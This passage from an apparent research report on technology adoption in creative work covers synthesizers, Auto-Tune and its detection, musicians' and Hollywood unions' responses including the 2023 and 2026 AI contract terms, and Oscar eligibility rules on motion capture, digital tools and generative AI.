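Synthesizers also created paid work for people who could program them. Few DX7 owners could make their own sounds, so a small trade in ready-made sounds developed. Brett Sommer, a New Jersey musician whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed, worked as a programmer and keyboard consultant to theatre companies, including Long Beach. He was developing a system that would let one trained keyboard player perform a full theatre score.

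Whether such a system takes work from musicians depends on what a production would have used without it. On Broadway, that was a string section. Sommer mainly had schools in mind, many of which had no orchestra and sang along to pirated tapes, so a keyboard player would add a live musician. Small theatres could use a synthesizer to put on musicals when a band would have cost too much. Counting every player missing from a production with a synthesizer as a lost job would therefore overstate the damage.

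Some scores also call for a synthesizer's own sound. *Synthesizers, Virtual Orchestras, and Ableton Live* (2019), a study of Broadway orchestras, points out that orchestrators need digital instruments to reproduce hip hop and electronic music convincingly, though producers can use the same instruments to save money. Amateurs gained more from synthesizers than professionals did. In 1988, Bruce MacDonald of Berklee College of Music told The Christian Science Monitor that the amateur experience was growing and the professional one shrinking. Nobody seems to have counted the new programming and keyboard jobs, so the net effect on employment is unknown. The *Grand Hotel* example suggests that jobs were lost where orchestras already existed.

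### How Auto-Tune corrects a voice

Auto-Tune first has to identify the note being sung. A sung note is a wave that repeats, and the number of repeats per second is its fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. A standard way to find this frequency is to compare the recording with a delayed copy of itself. The delay that gives the best match is the length of one repeat, or about 2.3 milliseconds at 430 repeats per second.

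The software then finds the nearest permitted note. In the notation that Wager, Tzanetakis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Autotuner*, use to describe it, notes have the same numbers as in MIDI, with one number for each key on a piano keyboard. A frequency f in hertz corresponds to the number:

p = 69 + 12 log₂(f / 440)

The A above middle C, at 440 hertz, is MIDI note 69. A singer who aims for that A but produces 430 hertz is at 68.6, four-tenths of a semitone flat. Auto-Tune corrects this by multiplying the voice's frequency by 440/430.

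The engineer chooses the scale, and a wrong choice can make the tuning worse. The E-flat major scale contains A-flat, which is number 68, but not A. With that setting, the software would pull the same note down by six-tenths of a semitone, away from the pitch the singer intended. The engineer can also move each note separately by hand.

The last step is to correct the pitch, at a rate the engineer controls with a setting called retune speed. At the fastest setting, the software moves the voice to the target as soon as it detects a pitch. A smooth slide from one note to another then becomes a series of steps, because the software allows only the notes of the scale. The software also flattens vibrato, the small regular wavering of a held note, into a constant pitch. Human voices do neither of these things, so the effect is obvious.

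A slower setting moves the pitch towards the target over a fraction of a second, which preserves the moment singers naturally take to settle on a note. It also leaves most of the vibrato alone. A typical vibrato swings above and below the note five or six times a second, too fast for a slow correction to follow, and the swings roughly cancel out. The correction therefore acts mainly on the average error, which is what the engineer wanted to remove. Wager and colleagues describe the choice of setting as a tradeoff between accurate pitch and natural variation.

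### From "Believe" to standard practice

Auto-Tune went on sale in 1997. A year later, Cher's "Believe" made its fastest setting famous, and T-Pain built a style around it on the 2005 album *Rappa Ternt Sanga*. Rappers have since recorded while hearing their corrected voices in headphones, so they can play with the effect as they perform.

Most engineers used Auto-Tune for ordinary pitch corrections. Andy Hildebrand, who invented it, said its biggest effect was on studio economics. Studios had spent a lot of time getting singers on pitch as well as getting a good emotional performance. With Auto-Tune, they recorded the emotional performance, sent the singer home and fixed the pitch afterwards.

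Marshall (2014) writes in *A Brief History of Auto-Tune* that by 2014 tuning had become "the rule, not the exception". Marshall, who was studying recording studios for a doctorate, describes an engineer who tuned the vocals of a band with a rough, garage-rock reputation. The band complained that they sounded too good. The engineer could not in good conscience leave the vocals alone, so tuned them again, this time pulling some of the original notes out of tune to hide the work.

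By then tuning a vocal was a standard skill for engineers, and some vocal producers specialised in it, so the software had become part of routine studio work. Engineers had adopted it on singers' behalf, and a singer who had gone home might not know how much the engineer had changed. The share of singers who use Auto-Tune, the share of engineers who use it and the share of recordings that contain it could therefore be very different.

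### Concealed use

The band's complaint is an example of concealed use, meaning professional use that is undisclosed and hard to detect in the finished work. Concealment had little effect on the count of digital films, because crews had little reason to hide their cameras and film databases list them. But album credits rarely mention tuning, some singers and bands have a reputation to protect, and engineers judge a tuning job partly by whether anyone can hear it.

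Counting tuned songs by ear would catch the fast settings and miss most of the slow ones. The count would start with a handful of songs in 1998, rise after T-Pain's success, and fall again if the fashion changed, even if engineers were tuning nearly every vocal throughout. It would therefore date adoption too late and underestimate its extent. Surveys of musicians' use of generative AI have a similar weakness when musicians would rather not admit using it.

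The best-known figure is that about 99% of recorded music used pitch correction as early as 2010. Marshall attributes it to Daniel Griffiths, editor of the magazine Future Music, who offered it as a rough estimate. Marshall notes that exact numbers are hard to find and says only that most commercial music of the previous decade or so had "most likely" been tuned. Griffiths was well placed to know how studios worked, so his estimate is some evidence, but it isn't based on a sample of songs.

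Researchers seem not to have tried to detect tuned vocals until recently. *Spectrogram-Based Detection of Auto-Tuned Vocals in Music Recordings* (Gohari, Bestagini and colleagues, 2024) reports finding no earlier work on detecting Auto-Tune. Without a way to detect it, nobody could have used recordings to measure what share of pop songs were tuned. The shares that people quote must come from insiders' impressions, unless someone surveyed engineers, and Marshall cites no such survey.

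### How the 2024 detector works

Gohari and colleagues built a program that estimates whether a vocal has been pitch-corrected. It uses existing software to separate the vocals from the instruments, cuts the vocals into ten-second segments and discards the nearly silent ones. It then turns each remaining segment into a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment, with the frequencies spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them.

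An image-recognition network then reduces each picture to a list of 512 numbers. During training, the network compared three segments at a time, two of one kind and one of the other, such as two tuned and one untuned. Training adjusted the network until the two matching segments produced similar lists. A second, smaller network uses the list to estimate the probability that the segment is tuned. The program labels a whole song as tuned if enough of its segments are.

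Training the detector required examples of the same singing with and without correction, and no such collection existed. Gohari and colleagues made one from 10.1 hours of recordings by 20 professional singers and from 100 professionally recorded songs with separate vocal tracks. They wrote a pitch-correction program that measured the pitch of each short slice of sound and moved it to the nearest note. They tested the detector on 50 other songs, each in an original and a corrected version.

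The best version of the detector classified 94.75% of segments correctly, compared with 79.33% for an existing program for detecting fake speech. It caught 96.75% of the tuned segments, and 93.04% of the segments it flagged were tuned, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the untuned ones. After heavy MP3 compression, its accuracy fell to 81%, and the four versions of the detector ranged from 81% to 88%. The compression was harsher than listeners normally encounter, and a researcher working from CDs could avoid much of that loss.

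### Whether the detector could supply a yearly series

In principle, a researcher could run the detector on the hits of each year since 1990 and plot the share that it flags. The errors would matter less than one might expect if they stayed constant. If s is the proportion of tuned segments that the detector catches, f the proportion of untuned ones that it wrongly flags, and q the proportion that it flags overall, the true share p is:

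p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The test results give an s of 0.9675 and an f of about 0.072. If 10% of segments in a year were tuned, the detector would flag about 16%, and the formula would correct that to 10%.

However, these error rates come from an artificial kind of tuning. The program that made the training examples moved every slice of sound straight to the nearest note, which resembles Auto-Tune's fastest setting. Gohari and colleagues say they were looking for extensive tuning, and they acknowledge that their collection had no professionally tuned songs. They also report that the detector did well on a few real songs, but a few songs cannot establish an error rate for gentle tuning.

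If the detector caught only 30% of gently tuned segments, then in a year when engineers had gently tuned 90% of vocals, it would flag about 28%. The formula with the published error rates would then give an estimate of only 23% instead of the actual 90%.

Some of the songs used as untuned examples may have been tuned. They were professional recordings, and by Marshall's account most commercial recordings of that period had probably already been pitch-corrected. If some of these songs had been, the detector learned to treat gentle tuning as normal singing. Gohari and colleagues do not say that they checked the songs' history. Such tuning would not change the test scores, because the test songs came from the same collection, but it would make the detector worse at the task a forecaster needs it for.

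To build a useful series, researchers would need studios to supply vocals from before and after professional tuning, at several retune speeds, so they could measure how often the detector catches tuning at each speed. They would also need its false-alarm rate, which they could estimate from songs released before 1997, before Auto-Tune was available. That estimate would be imperfect because recording styles have changed since then. Without these measurements, the detector is useful for finding heavy correction but cannot date the spread of ordinary correction.

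### What a forecaster can enter for each

The most defensible starting point for measuring synthesizer adoption is the Minimoog of 1970, the first model that musicians could buy in an ordinary shop. Starting from Moog's earlier modules would add about five years. Starting from the DX7 would make the adoption period too short, because the count would begin with the product that succeeded. Counting film editing from 1992 makes the same mistake.

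The end date has to come from press descriptions. In June 1986 the trade magazine Recording Engineer/Producer reported that synthesizers and MIDI keyboards were being used in more and more sessions. By November 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor, the new sounds were so common that the public no longer noticed them. Most commercial pop and advertising sessions probably used synthesizers by some point between 1983 and 1988. The range starts in 1983 because an affordable instrument that could play chords arrived that year, along with MIDI.

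The entry for synthesizers is therefore 13 to 18 years from first sale to use in a majority of sessions. As with film editing, half of the people had probably used the new tool before half of the work was done with it, so the range is more likely to be too long than too short for a forecast about people.

Counting from its first sale in 1997, Auto-Tune probably took 3 to 13 years to reach majority use, sometime between 2000 and 2010. The 2010 limit is fairly safe, since Griffiths's 99% could be far too high and still leave a majority in that year. Marshall judged that most commercial music from the decade or so before 2014 had been tuned, which suggests a date of about 2004.

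The earlier limit of three years is a guess. Film editors took six years to reach the same point, using machines that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Auto-Tune could have taken three because an engineer could start using it without anyone's permission, but no source shows that it did.

Neither case gives a reliable 10–90 time. If 99% of music really was tuned in 2010, Auto-Tune went from 10% to 90% adoption in less than 13 years. For synthesizers, even rough adoption shares are not available for two different dates.

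## How unions and guilds responded, and what it changed

The adoption times for editing systems, cameras and synthesizers could partly reflect how strongly workers resisted them. If unions delayed one tool by years but not another, a forecaster would have to adjust for that before combining the cases. Unions can also change pay and staffing without changing how fast a tool spreads.

Unions and guilds have responded to new tools in four ways. They have tried to ban a tool, make employers hire a minimum number of people, claim a share of the money the tool earns, or require employers to get workers' consent or preserve their credit. A ban aims to stop adoption, while payment, consent and credit mostly change the terms of adoption. Minimum staffing can do both, because employers have less reason to buy a machine that doesn't save them wages.

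### The 1982 motion against synthesizers

In 1982, one branch of Britain's Musicians' Union voted to ban the synthesizer. The best evidence is that the national union never made the ban policy, although people often say it did.

The singer Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with several synthesizer players, after bringing an orchestra on his previous tour. On 23 May, the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers, drum machines and other electronic equipment that could imitate ordinary instruments. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*, which relies on a book by Dylan Jones, reports that members feared technicians would fill the orchestra pits of West End theatres.

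In the introduction to *Players' work time*, their history of the union, Williamson and Cloonan (2016) describe the branch as the union's most important for many years and put between a third and a half of all members in London. But the branch could not make policy for the whole country. According to *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022), the motion never became official policy, and in November the union's national Executive Committee passed a much more nuanced resolution on synthesizers.

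The popular accounts disagree about that resolution. MusicRadar, citing the union history project's website, says the May motion was never policy, but it describes the later resolution as a ban that the union hardly enforced and lifted in 1997. Duxson also mentions the union lifting a ban in the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with there never having been one. Neither article quotes the resolution.

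John Morton, the union's general secretary from 1971 to 1990, told One Two Testing's *Gig Tactics* (1985) that the complaints about Manilow did not amount to "a policy on synthesisers" and were the reaction of people whose work had changed. He also counted synthesizer players and drum-machine operators among the union's session members. Morton had reason to play down an embarrassing episode, but he could hardly have said this to a musicians' magazine while a national ban was in force. Cloonan and Williamson, who worked in the union's archive, write in Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?* that people often wrongly accused the union of trying to ban new technology.

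The motion does not seem to have slowed adoption either. Shops had sold synthesizers for 12 years by then, and the instruments probably became standard in commercial sessions within the next six years. One Two Testing's *Synth Special* (November 1982) reviewed 24 keyboards in a single issue. Some synthesizer players, many of them union members, formed a short-lived rival organisation called the Union of Sound Synthesists. MusicRadar found no report of anyone being stopped from playing a synthesizer.

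Morton wanted certain engagements fully staffed, whether the substitute for players was a synthesizer or an organ. "That job's worth 10 people, 10 people ought to be working on it," he said. He did not object to bands using synthesizers on their own records, but a commercial arranger who hired two string players and filled in the rest with a synthesizer, clearly to avoid paying a full section, could expect trouble. The union does not seem to have written this distinction down.

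### Sound films, records and royalties

The union had learned from an earlier defeat. Cinemas used to employ orchestras to accompany silent films. When sound films reached Britain in 1928, the union simply opposed them, and its journal assured members that audiences would tire of mechanical music. Izod recalls in *Screen Tests* that the journal had been more realistic in July 1925, when it warned that "no organisation can stand against the public tastes, caprice, and fashion".

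By 1932 about 4,000 British cinemas showed sound films and only 900 were still silent, according to *Musicians as Workers* (Cloonan, 2014). The share with sound had risen from almost none to over 80% in about four years, faster than Hollywood's move to digital cameras. The 1931 census found 38% of male musicians and 32% of female musicians out of work. Union membership fell from just over 20,000 in 1928 to 6,740 in 1936, partly because of the economic depression. When Williamson and Cloonan interviewed union officials in 2014, two of them, unprompted, cited the response to sound films as a mistake to avoid repeating.

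After that the union generally tried to control new technology or to take a share of its profits. American musicians did the same with records. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because radio stations and jukeboxes were using them in place of live players. Record companies released recordings they already had and recorded singers, who mostly did not belong to the union, with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944.

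The record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to play free public concerts. After a 1947 law barred employers from paying into funds that unions alone controlled, the musicians struck again in 1948 and won a replacement fund with an independent trustee. The royalties went to live musicians who had lost work to records, not only to those who played on them.

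Records had been a mass-market product for decades when the musicians' union went on strike against the record companies in 1942. The strike interrupted production for as long as 27 months. Afterwards the companies went on making records as before, but at a slightly higher cost because the union had won a permanent payment.

Britain's union copied the idea. Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL), which the record companies set up in 1934, licensed broadcasters and venues to play records in public. By the 1950s it was passing the union significant sums on behalf of session players, which the union spent on live concerts. Under "needletime" agreements, PPL also limited how many records the BBC could play. Cloonan reports that the union was not formally a party to these agreements, but it pressed PPL to keep the limits tight. The union's members played on the records, and the companies feared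 a strike like the American ones.

Needletime lasted more than fifty years, until the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a British competition regulator, ruled it a restraint of trade in 1988. It is the clearest case of musicians holding back the use of a technology that was already widespread, though some people in the record industry wanted limits too, because they thought radio play might reduce sales. The BBC was also the only domestic radio broadcaster for most of the period, so one set of agreements covered nearly all broadcasts. Commercial stations, which began in 1973, resisted the limits.

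The policy worked against some members. By the mid-1960s many musicians cared most about making records and hearing them on the radio, and they came to see the union as useless or a hindrance. Cloonan and Williamson observe that few people would say live musicians' opportunities in British radio have improved since the needletime limits ended. But this is only weak evidence that the limits protected jobs, because stations were changing in other ways at the same time.

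From 1965 to 1978, the union also maintained an embargo on recording library music in Britain, a small market (Roy 2023, *Under suspicion*). Library music is stock music that film and television producers can license without hiring a composer. Publishers responded by recording abroad, so the embargo changed where they recorded the music more than whether producers used it.

### Minimum staffing on Broadway and in Britain

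Broadway musicians have relied on staffing rules. Their union, Local 802 of the American Federation of Musicians, negotiates a minimum number of players for each theatre, so the producers of *Grand Hotel* could replace only the string players above that minimum.

In 2003 Broadway's producers wanted to abolish the minimum number of musicians each theatre had to employ. They prepared to keep shows open during a strike with virtual orchestras, computer systems that play a score and can follow a conductor's tempo. The musicians went on strike in March, and actors and stagehands refused to cross their picket lines, which closed nearly all Broadway musicals for four days. The settlement cut the minimum for the largest theatres from between 24 and 26 players to 18 or 19.

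The musicians kept a minimum orchestra size, but the producers got it reduced by about a quarter. Synthesizers were already routine in theatre orchestras, and the rule limited how many musicians they could replace without banning them. Shows can still use small bands, because many theatres have lower minimums and producers can apply for an exemption on artistic grounds.

In Britain the union sometimes bargained over staffing show by show. When the skater Robin Cousins planned a touring ice show with taped music, the union insisted on a live orchestra. Cousins refused, and the show did not go ahead. Jayne Torvill and Christopher Dean had earlier agreed to use a tape that musicians recorded specially for their show. Morton told One Two Testing that the union would probably have accepted the same from Cousins, plus some work for a band at the start, in the interval or at the end. The dispute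 was about paid work for musicians, whether in the recording studio or at the show.

Theatres were easier to bargain with than most employers of musicians. Theatre managers who signed up to a 1983 agreement could not hire non-union musicians, until the Employment Act 1990 effectively outlawed such arrangements. Most musicians work in places where a union can't see what happens. A 2012 report for the union found that 94% of musicians worked freelance for all or part of their income. Britain has never had an all-out musicians' strike. The union's power has declined even in theatres. In 2014 the National Theatre ended the contracts of five *War Horse* musicians and replaced them with recorded music, despite the union's objections.

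Where the union couldn't force employers to agree, it tried persuasion. Angliss, in *Material Culture and Electronic Sound*, writes that unions in both countries responded to the first commercial drum machines and samplers, in the 1950s and early 1960s, by stressing the "dehumanising" influence of machines. There is no sign that this argument kept the instruments out of studios.

### Editors, camera crews and animators

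The Hollywood guilds for editors, camera crews and animators do not seem to have made rules against digital editing, digital cameras or computer animation. The editors' guild worried about how assistants would learn the job, and the Animation Guild retrained members for computer work. The camera guild admitted digital imaging technicians, who look after picture files on set, much as the British musicians' union did with DJs in the 1990s.

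These guilds had less reason to oppose the new tools. An editor who learned to use an Avid could keep working as an editor under the same contract, while a violinist whose part went to a synthesizer lost the job. Resistance was strongest where one person bought the tool and another lost work to it.

The shorter adoption times in the reference class, such as the roughly three years film editing took to go from 10% to 90% adoption, come mostly from changes that unions did not resist. A forecaster therefore has no reason to shorten them to remove delays caused by opposition, but they may be too short for a trade whose union does resist.

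Generative AI has made these guilds more cautious. In 2024 IATSE, the crews' union to which all three belong, won a contract term that bars employers from requiring any employee to write prompts for an AI system if doing so would displace another employee covered by the contract.

### The AI terms for writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, negotiated its first AI terms in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, only a few months before talks began. According to Written By, the guild's magazine, studios were already trying to pile more work onto fewer writers, and AI was one factor in the strike that followed. DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, gives its length as 148 days. The resulting contract had four main AI provisions:

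- AI cannot be the writer. Studios cannot treat text that AI generates as a literary work or as source material, so they cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild kept the right to argue that studios may not use writers' scripts to train AI.

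The AI rules in Hollywood writers' 2023 contract mainly protect credit and choice. GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* explains that a writer can choose to use AI, and one who did so every week with the studio's agreement would be complying with the rules. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reposts the guild's summary under a misleading headline. As with synthesizers in 1982, popular accounts described a dispute over terms as a ban.

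The next WGA contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. According to the guild's own summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The company does not have to reach agreement or pay anything.

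Health insurance was a much larger issue than AI in the 2026 talks. The guild expects its health fund to receive at least $321 million extra over the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The AI clause has no sum attached. The guild also extended a staffing rule, so companies must now employ two writers besides the showrunner during production on some streaming and pay-television series. The rule does not mention AI, but it would protect those jobs even if AI made writing faster.

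Actors had a different problem, because a studio could copy their faces or voices. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters, struck for 118 days in 2023. Its contract requires a producer to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, and to describe how the production will use it. If a replica does work the actor would otherwise have done in person, the producer generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked.

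A wholly invented performer is harder to regulate through consent, since there is no individual to give it. The 2023 contract uses the term "synthetic performer" for such a figure, and requires a producer who wants to use one in place of a human to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment.

The contract clause on synthetic performers drew attention in September 2025, when the producer Eline Van der Velden said that talent agents were interested in representing Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic AI character from a company she runs. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, built on the work of performers who had not given permission or been paid. It also reminded producers that their contracts required notice and bargaining before they used a synthetic performer.

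The contract does not forbid such characters, and it binds only producers who have signed it. An independent company that has not signed could make a film starring Norwood without consulting the union. The union therefore has the most influence over studios that need its members for other films. Those studios were still negotiating new contracts with the actors' and directors' unions when the writers reached their deal in April 2026 (Ulaby 2026, NPR).

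### Whether resistance always fails

The table sets each response beside how widely the technology had spread when the union acted.

| Response | Type | State of adoption | Effect on speed | Effect on terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British opposition to sound films, from 1928 | Ban | Just arriving; over 80% of cinemas by 1932 | None visible | None visible |
| American recording strike, 1942–44 | Temporary ban to win payment | Records long established | Interrupted recording | Royalty fund for live concerts |
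| Needletime, 1930s to 1988 | Limit on use | Records and radio both common | Restricted records on air | More broadcast work for live players |
| Central London motion, 1982 | Ban | 12 years after synthesizers reached shops | None visible | None visible |
| Broadway strike, 2003 | Minimum staffing | Synthesizers routine | Limited replacement | Kept a lower minimum |
| Writers' contract, 2023 | Credit and consent | About ten months after ChatGPT | Unknown | Protected credit and choice |
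| Actors' contract, 2023 | Consent and payment | About a year after ChatGPT | Unknown | Consent and pay for replicas |

Critics of the British musicians' union have a case. The sociologist Simon Frith thought it was out of touch with rock musicians, and the political scientist John Street called its policy "merely reactionary". Both outright bans in the table failed. Cloonan replies that workers whom a machine might replace don't expect their union to do nothing. This explains why the union opposed new technology but does not show that opposing it worked.

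Most union and guild responses other than bans won something. American musicians got a royalty, Broadway musicians kept a staffing minimum, and writers kept control over their credit. The view that resistance always fails comes partly from considering only bans and judging them only by whether the technology spread. Synthesizers spread on Broadway, but at least some players in the largest theatres kept jobs that producers wanted to cut.

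These gains depended on bargaining power. Williamson and Cloonan adopt the argument that workers' power comes from their ability to disrupt production, the scarcity of their labour and their political influence. American recording musicians could stop the production of most new records, and Broadway musicians could close shows with other unions' help. Most freelance illustrators have no comparable contract or workplace to close, so the gains of Hollywood writers and Broadway musicians are a poor guide to what illustrators could win.

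The list may also make unions look more effective than they were. Historians and journalists more often record ridiculous bans and strikes that ended in a settlement than demands that employers ignored. It is also impossible to observe what Broadway orchestras would look like without minimums.

The evidence gives little reason to add years for a union ban when forecasting how many professionals will use generative AI. There is more reason to expect slower adoption where a powerful union bargains with a few large employers, as with needletime. The 2023 contracts also differ from most earlier cases because they came very early, before anyone could know how the tools would fit into the work. Past cases include no good example of a strong union agreeing to detailed terms at that stage, so we can't tell from them how much such terms will slow adoption.

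Under guild rules, a writer needs the company's permission to use AI, and some might use it without asking. The rule that protects writers who refuse AI could therefore increase concealed use and cause a survey of guild members to undercount AI use.

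## How awards bodies changed their eligibility rules

Awards bodies set eligibility rules that determine which works or contributions can compete for a prize. A forecaster might look at awards for two reasons. A top prize for a film edited on a computer could be a sign that computer editing has become normal in the profession. Eligibility rules could also slow adoption if filmmakers avoid a tool that would make their work ineligible for an Oscar.

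### The dispute over *Tron*

People who think awards bodies resist new tools usually cite *Tron* (1982). In 2010 Joseph Kosinski, who directed the sequel, said the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, had disqualified *Tron* from the visual effects category because it considered using a computer "cheating". /Film repeats the claim in a headline.

Two people who made *Tron* give different accounts of why it missed an effects nomination. In CinemaTech's *Tron's 25th Anniversary* (2007), the director, Steven Lisberger, recalls learning of a statement that his team had cheated by using computers, but does not say who made it. The animator Bill Kroyer told Film Stories that the film "wasn't disqualified" and that voters passed it over. According to Kroyer, members of the effects branch watched the shots, could not tell what they were seeing, and suspected cheating.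 When the effects supervisor, Richard Taylor, invited questions after presenting the work, one person eventually asked what kind of camera the crew had used. The nominees were *Blade Runner*, *Poltergeist* and *E.T.*, which won.

Kroyer and Lisberger both mention the suspicion that using computers was cheating, but neither mentions a rule against it. Only the popular version of the story includes a formal disqualification. The Academy let *Tron* compete, since it was nominated for sound and costume design. Neither account comes from a voter, and Kroyer was speaking more than forty years later, but "passed over" fits the evidence better than "disqualified".

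The missing nomination is poor evidence about adoption, because voters can't easily judge a shot if they can't tell how it was made. Kroyer says voters later had the opposite problem, when effects became so good that experts could no longer spot them. Contenders now have to show how they made their shots in before-and-after reels. Members must watch these reels to vote in the final round, under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026).

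### Motion capture and the definition of animation

Animators traditionally create movement one frame at a time, by drawing it, posing a model or setting positions in a computer. Motion capture records a performer's movements, and a computer transfers them to a character. *Happy Feet* (2006) used the method and won the Oscar for best animated feature. Pixar responded in the end credits of *Ratatouille* by promising "100% Genuine Animation!" with no motion capture.

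The Academy had defined an animated feature as one made with a frame-by-frame technique. For films released in 2007, it tightened the wording to require that "movement and characters' performances" be created that way. Animated Views' *AMPAS revises Oscar's animated feature definition* interpreted the change as an attempt to avoid controversy over motion capture. That year the Academy ruled Robert Zemeckis's motion-capture film *Beowulf* ineligible, then reversed the decision.

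In 2010 the Academy added a sentence to its rules for animated features: "Motion capture by itself is not an animation technique" (reprinted in Cartoon Brew's *New Academy Rules for Animated Features*). The words "by itself" meant that films could still qualify if animators had reworked the recorded movement, so someone had to decide how much reworking was enough.

IBTimes' *The fine lines of motion-capture animation films* reports that in 2011 the Academy's animation branch asked the makers of *The Adventures of Tintin*, *Happy Feet Two* and *Mars Needs Moms* to explain their intent. Most people who followed the category expected all three to qualify, largely for reasons other than technique. Rejecting *Happy Feet Two* would have cast doubt on the Oscar its predecessor had won, and *Tintin* was by Steven Spielberg, whom few people wanted to offend. The category also needed 16 entrants to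 have five nominees instead of four, and it still had only 15 with these three films.

By 2011 no actor had received a nomination for a performance-capture film. Andy Serkis, who played the ape Caesar in *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, thought some actors objected to the technique because the performer's own face never appears.

The rule on motion capture is no longer in force. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences had extended it to real-time puppetry by the 2019 edition of its *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award*, and the rule remained in the edition for 2024 films. For 2025 films, the Academy replaced the whole definition that contained it (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2025).

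| Films released | How movement had to be created | Motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2007 | Film made with a frame-by-frame technique | Not mentioned |
| From 2007 | Movement and performances made frame by frame | Not mentioned |
| From 2010 | Same | Not an animation technique by itself |
| By 2019, until 2024 | Same | Same, and real-time puppetry added |
| From 2025 | "By any human means" | Not mentioned |

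The definition now concerns whether people made the movement, rather than how they made it. At least 75% of the running time must still include animation, now specifically of the main subject or subjects. Every entrant must also explain how the film qualifies, which until 2024 was required only for films that viewers could mistake for live action.

The 2010 sentence is no longer current policy, although the Academy did not list the new definition among the substantive changes it announced in April 2025. The Academy announced no further change to the definition for 2026 films.

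Another dispute had already shown how hard the old definition was to apply. In October 2022 the Academy ruled Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* ineligible, according to Solzy at the Movies' *Apollo 10 1/2 Ineligible for Best Animated Feature* (2022). The film used rotoscoping, in which artists draw over filmed actors. The Academy later accepted it as animated, the Austin Chronicle reported.

A harder case under the new definition soon followed. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) reported in October that Fable Studio would submit an AI-generated film of the same name for best animated feature. Fable made the film with Zack London, a YouTuber known as Gossip Goblin, and planned to open it in American cinemas on 4 December. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists a record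 38 films, but not this one.

The Academy gave no reasons with the list. A committee might have decided that software, not people, created the movement, or Fable might not have completed its entry. The rules also exclude films that showed more than 15% of their running time online or on television before reaching cinemas. The film's absence therefore does not prove that the Academy excludes AI animation.

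### The first Oscars for digital editing and cinematography

Walter Murch won the editing Oscar for *The English Patient* (1996), often called the first digitally edited film to win it. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' list of winners doesn't include the equipment editors used, so it can't confirm this. In an interview for Web of Stories, Murch said he started editing the film on a KEM, a machine for editing celluloid, because the director, Anthony Minghella, wanted to stay with film. Murch had proposed working digitally, but he had used the Avid, a digital editing system, only for music videos and some effects sequences and would have had to learn it properly.

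Digital editing overtook hand cutting in 1995, a year before the release of the film that won the award. Anyone who waited for the award as a sign that the profession had changed would have seen it only when roughly four in five Hollywood films were already edited digitally.

For cameras, the award came much earlier. *Slumdog Millionaire* (2008) won the cinematography Oscar in February 2009, four years before digital cameras overtook film in 2013. Measured from the film's release year, as for editing, the gap is five years. According to BTL News, this was the first year digitally shot features competed for the award, and another nominee, *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, was shot mostly on a digital Viper camera.

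*Slumdog Millionaire* was also shot partly on film. Its cinematographer, Anthony Dod Mantle, used as many as five film stocks, and a Canon stills camera for crowd scenes. *Digital Oscars!* (2009), a post on an online forum, puts the share shot on 35mm film at about 40% but gives no source.

Danny Boyle wanted small cameras for *Slumdog Millionaire* that could move quickly through the slums of Mumbai without disturbing people. The crew used a Silicon Imaging SI-2K, which recorded to laptops carried in backpacks. They packed the laptops in dry ice so they would not fail in the heat, replaced the ice every hour, and used up to 45 pounds a day. Boyle had planned to shoot only certain scenes digitally, but he liked the results and kept adding more. The film showed that digital cameras could produce award-winning work in conditions that suited them, but few productions in 2009 would have wanted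 to work this way.

The first award for a new tool can come before or after the crossover even if voters do not care about the tool at all. Suppose that each year's winner were a random choice from that year's films. The chance that no digital film has won after n years is:

P = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of films made digitally in the first year, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. On the adoption curve for editing, the shares from 1992 to 1996 are about 1.5%, 6%, 20%, 50% and 80%. These shares give a 26% chance that a digitally edited film had won by 1994, 63% by 1995 and 93% by 1996. The first win would most likely come around the 1995 crossover or just after it.

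Digital cameras spread more slowly. Extending their curve back from a 21% share in 2008 gives about 2% in 2002 and 10% in 2006. These shares imply about a 50% chance that at least one digital film had won by 2008, when digital cameras were still far from a majority. In a slow transition, a minority tool has many years in which it could win by chance, so the first win tends to come early in the transition.

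Real voters do not choose at random, the films they nominate kept using celluloid for longer than most films did, and the earlier camera shares are extrapolations. But the calculation explains both dates without assuming that voters favoured digital cameras or were slow to accept digital editing. A forecaster cannot use the first award to date adoption without already knowing how fast the tool was spreading, and in that case the award date adds little information.

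### The Oscar rules on generative AI

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences first mentioned generative AI in its rules in April 2025, after an argument over *The Brutalist*. OPB's *Oscar voters actually need to watch the nominated movies now* (2025) reports that the film's makers had used an AI tool to improve Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian accents. The Academy wrote in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) that such tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and that voters should consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship".

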